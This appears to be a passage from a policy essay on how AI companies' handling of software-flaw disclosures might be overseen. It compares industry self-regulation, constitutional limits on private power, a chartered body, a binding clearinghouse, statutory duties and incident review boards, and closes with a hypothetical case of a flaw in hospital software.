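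The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Carlton Fields' *Against All Odds, Alpine Wins Important Injunction* points out that firms must in practice join FINRA to sell securities in the United States. FINRA also enforces federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can reverse its penalties.

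AI companies meet few of these conditions. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a utility that admitted a problem at a plant didn't lose customers to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, and when the government shut off one company's newest models in June, the other stood to gain. No law requires AI companies to join an industry oversight body. Broad participation looks easier to achieve than the other conditions, since both companies already belong to Akrites.

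Free Systems suggests two substitutes for a membership law. Cloud providers could refuse to host models from companies outside the body, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from those models and may not want to refuse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. An online advertising group that relies on the threat of FTC enforcement has issued more than 120 compliance actions. The threat gives a promise some force, but a company can avoid it by promising very little. Self-regulation could therefore start quickly but would probably stay weak.

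### The constitutional limit on private power

Congress could strengthen an industry body by law, but under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give a private body governmental power without supervising its use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court rejected a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller competitors. Four years later it accepted a revised law that let producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

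The Court used the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that makes telecommunications affordable across the country, and a private nonprofit estimates how much money the fund needs. The Court allowed this because the commission appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and sets the final charge. The commission may accept the nonprofit's figures without much argument, as long as the figures have no effect until the commission accepts them.

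FINRA has more power than that nonprofit. When it tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities, Alpine sued. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes the dilemma Alpine posed. If FINRA is private, Congress may have given it too much power without enough supervision. If it is governmental, the Constitution's Appointments Clause limits how it can choose the officers who hear its cases.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) reports that the court called review after an expulsion a "largely academic exercise". According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the firm would have had to close its trading business by then, and the SEC could not undo that. The same reasoning supports notice before an AI company cuts off a defender,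 because a hospital can't undo an attack that succeeded while it waited for a hearing.

The law is still unsettled. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). In April 2026 a trial judge ruled that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

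Two other appeals courts have disagreed about a private horse-racing authority that can fine people before the Federal Trade Commission reviews its decision. By September 2026, the government had asked the Supreme Court to step in. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a private body with government power need the same kind of appointment as federal officers, which is a stricter view than most of these judges take.

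Anthropic can still choose its own customers under this limit, because that choice doesn't use any public power granted by Congress. The limit would matter if a law required every software maker to meet deadlines set by an AI industry body. A federal agency would then have to approve the deadlines, and it would be safer for the agency to review any severe penalty before it took effect.

### An independent chartered body

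Congress could charter the independent public-private body that Anthropic suggested in April and fund it through a levy on AI companies. Hospitals, utilities and open-source maintainers could have seats alongside those companies. The body could hear appeals, inspect stored findings and decide who gets help first when engineers are scarce. It would not sell models or supply intelligence agencies. Foreign members could represent hospitals abroad.

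Congress would struggle to make such a body independent of both the companies and the president. If a statute created it and officials appointed most of its board, courts might treat it as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with Amtrak. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin, 2026) discusses the Court's June ruling against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. After that ruling, a president could probably dismiss the leaders of a governmental body with real power. A private body would avoid that problem, but an agency would have to supervise its use of any public power.

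Contracts could avoid both difficulties. Meta agreed to let its Oversight Board overrule its decisions about what people may post, and Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly agree to obey a panel's rulings on admission. Congress would not have to delegate anything. But a company can refuse to sign or renew a contract, and Free Systems acknowledges that the rest of Meta's industry has yet to join its board. Contracts therefore suit appeals and inspections, which are a small burden on a company, better than decisions that might require it to assign its best engineers to another company's customers.

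### A government clearinghouse with binding powers

Gold Eagle depends on what the executive order, quoted in McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, calls "voluntary collaboration". Congress could turn it into a binding clearinghouse with the power to require AI companies to report serious flaws in essential software, decide which suppliers need help first, and order a company to give a supplier access to a model. A rejected supplier could ask a court to review the decision. Officials could also combine the reports with intelligence on foreign hackers.

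The government is poorly prepared for such a job. CISA is short of staff, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted at the end of July that the administration had published no rules for keeping companies' reports confidential. Companies put off by that uncertainty can now choose not to take part. A binding law would require them to report flaws anyway, to a program that the NSA helps run.

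CSIS wants a new federally funded research center, a nonprofit that works for the government under long contracts, to handle data on past breaches. CISA or another agency would supervise the center, which would remove names, protect companies' secrets and publish trends every quarter. This could work well for breaches but would help less with unrepaired flaws, because a thief can use a flaw in hospital software without knowing who reported it.

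### Legal duties on large coordinators

Congress could also leave the work with the companies and impose duties on those that do a lot of it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, takes this approach to the safety of AI models. It would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would have to publish plans for managing risk and hire outside verifiers licensed by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft text from Representative Obernolte's office, would have the verifiers judge whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

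The draft would require AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws, and CISA would award those developers grants for patching and maintenance. If officials counted the image library as critical, its three volunteers could then have a legal claim to a tool that they now get at a company's discretion.

Revenue is a poor way to decide which organizations should have oversight duties. A rich company might search only its own code, while a nonprofit such as Akrites could know of thousands of flaws in other people's software. The duties could instead apply to any organization that gives restricted tools to more than 100 others, or that knows of more than 500 unrepaired flaws in products it doesn't make. Anthropic would almost certainly meet the second criterion, since it has reported thousands of flaws that have no known patch.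 A university team that knows of a dozen flaws would be exempt.

The duties would be the five safeguards, and an agency would enforce them. The agency should also assign the auditors. The House draft lets each company hire its own, and a company that chooses its auditor can limit the review, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face review. Having the agency assign auditors who only advise, and impose any penalty itself, would also avoid most of the constitutional problems.

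A company could escape the duties by doing less, for example by no longer searching open-source code. Congress could discourage this by shielding compliant companies from some lawsuits, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act does for companies that share threat data. Congress should also leave state laws in place where it has no federal rule to replace them. Critics attacked the House draft mainly because it would override state rules on AI.

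### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Audits catch routine failures, but a serious incident needs an investigator the company did not choose. In 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a review board for major cyberattacks. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, it was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board drew its members from government and the security industry, and it couldn't compel anyone to testify.

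Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. Hackers whom the board linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. It also found that the company had left a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for months and corrected it only after the board kept asking.

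The board could not fine Microsoft, but its findings had consequences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress that June, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never published its findings. Six months later, when Microsoft investigated a possible leak from its early-warning program for security vendors, no board was in place to check its account.

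Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board would examine attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. Its five members would need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. They could subpoena witnesses but, like crash investigators, would not assign legal fault, which should make witnesses more candid.

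Markey's board would have the subpoena power that the earlier board lacked. Its independence is less certain, because a president might be able to dismiss members before their terms end. The board would also coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department imposed the June export controls and might be part of what the board has to investigate. The bill focuses on attacks by AI agents, so it might not cover a person who steals a company's list of unrepaired flaws. In November, members of both parties proposed a separate bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither bill had become law by early December.

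### Other proposals

Some proposals would mostly pay for defense. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, by Kertai and Castro for a center at the think tank ITIF, calls for $500 million in one-time matching credits, joint test environments and shared threat intelligence. Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act would spend $100 million on a CISA pilot that gives infrastructure operators free use of frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Public money would also give officials a reason to ask how the companies choose whom to admit.

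Other proposals deal with dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order could repeat June's interruption unless defenders had an exception or a fallback. A bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and pre-release testing.

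In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) propose an "AI Assurance Compact" under which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees and could publish what they learn about safety. The proposal is aimed at training and deployment, but evaluators with that much access could also see how a company stores flaws and how long it waits to report them. Of all these proposals, this one would do the most to check the coordinating work itself.

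Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government doesn't enforce existing laws.

### The case against more oversight

The most obvious danger of oversight is delay. Attackers now move so fast that a panel that took ten days to approve a warning could do more harm than an unfair warning would. This is a decisive reason not to require permission for each disclosure, but a much weaker objection to the safeguards proposed here, which mostly govern standing rules or let outsiders check decisions afterwards. Appeals take time, but without them rejected applicants would still have no access.

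More oversight also means that more people know about unrepaired flaws, and government offices leak too. Nextgov/FCW reported in October 2026 that a breach had exposed contact details and job information of Homeland Security staff. Inspections at the company and dated hashes reduce this risk because the outsider never keeps a copy of the flaw details, but an inspector can still remember what she read or take a bribe. A binding clearinghouse can't use these safeguards, because it has to collect the flaws to rank them.

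The hardest objection is that officials with power over admissions could use it politically. They could punish a company, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic after a quarrel over military uses, or favor a hospital in a friendly district. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reports that Cairncross lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security, so a company might also reasonably ask whether the next director will keep his promises.

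But having no oversight law did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon or from June's sudden export order. A law that lists the permitted reasons, requires notice and lets the company challenge the government in court would restrain officials as well as companies. The objection still counts heavily against giving one agency control of all five decisions, since whoever captured that agency would control them all.

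Industry can capture a regulator too. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits that a new competitor can't, and they help fund the research lawmakers rely on. Google's charitable arm, for example, funded the CSIS report. A threshold protects small newcomers, and a mixed panel is harder to capture than a single official, but neither fully solves the problem.

### A flaw in hospital software

Suppose an AI company's model finds a flaw in a records system that 600 hospitals use. The flaw lets anyone who can reach a hospital's login page change patients' medication orders. The system's supplier has never joined the company's program. On Wednesday the company notices one of its users trying to exploit the flaw at a real hospital. The table compares how the week might go under a binding clearinghouse and under legal duties on the company.

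| Day | Binding clearinghouse | Legal duties on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The company reports the flaw to officials, who check it | The company tells the supplier directly and records the time |
| Tuesday | Officials tell the supplier and order the company to give it the model | The supplier applies for the model; the company must decide quickly and give reasons |
| Wednesday | The company suspends the user; officials warn all 600 hospitals | The company suspends the user and alerts the supplier and CISA |
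| Friday | The supplier releases a patch, and officials order hospitals to install it or disconnect the login page | The supplier releases a patch, and each hospital decides when to install it |
| Afterwards | A hospital can challenge the order in court | An auditor checks the company's records and reports any delay |

Under legal duties, the supplier starts work a day earlier than it would with the clearinghouse, because no official has to check the report first. The difference could grow to weeks if the clearinghouse had a long queue. From Wednesday, the clearinghouse works better because it can warn every hospital and explain who is attacking. Under legal duties, CISA gets the alert but may not know which hospitals use the system unless the supplier shares its customer list.

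Installation is the hardest part under both. Two senators wrote in November that testing and installing patches can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). An order to install a patch by Monday could take medication records offline during surgery. The option to disconnect the login page is safer, though doctors working from home would lose access. A small rural network like Hillside might manage neither without help, whatever the law requires. Money for engineers would protect its patients more than a stricter deadline would.

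The two designs fail at different points, so a combination would work better than either alone. Legal duties should govern the companies' daily work, and an outside panel should hear appeals. The clearinghouse should get binding powers only over flaws that attackers are already using or trying to use. It could then demand the details, obtain the supplier's customer list, warn every affected operator and require the company to help the supplier. Those powers should expire after 30 days unless a court extends them.
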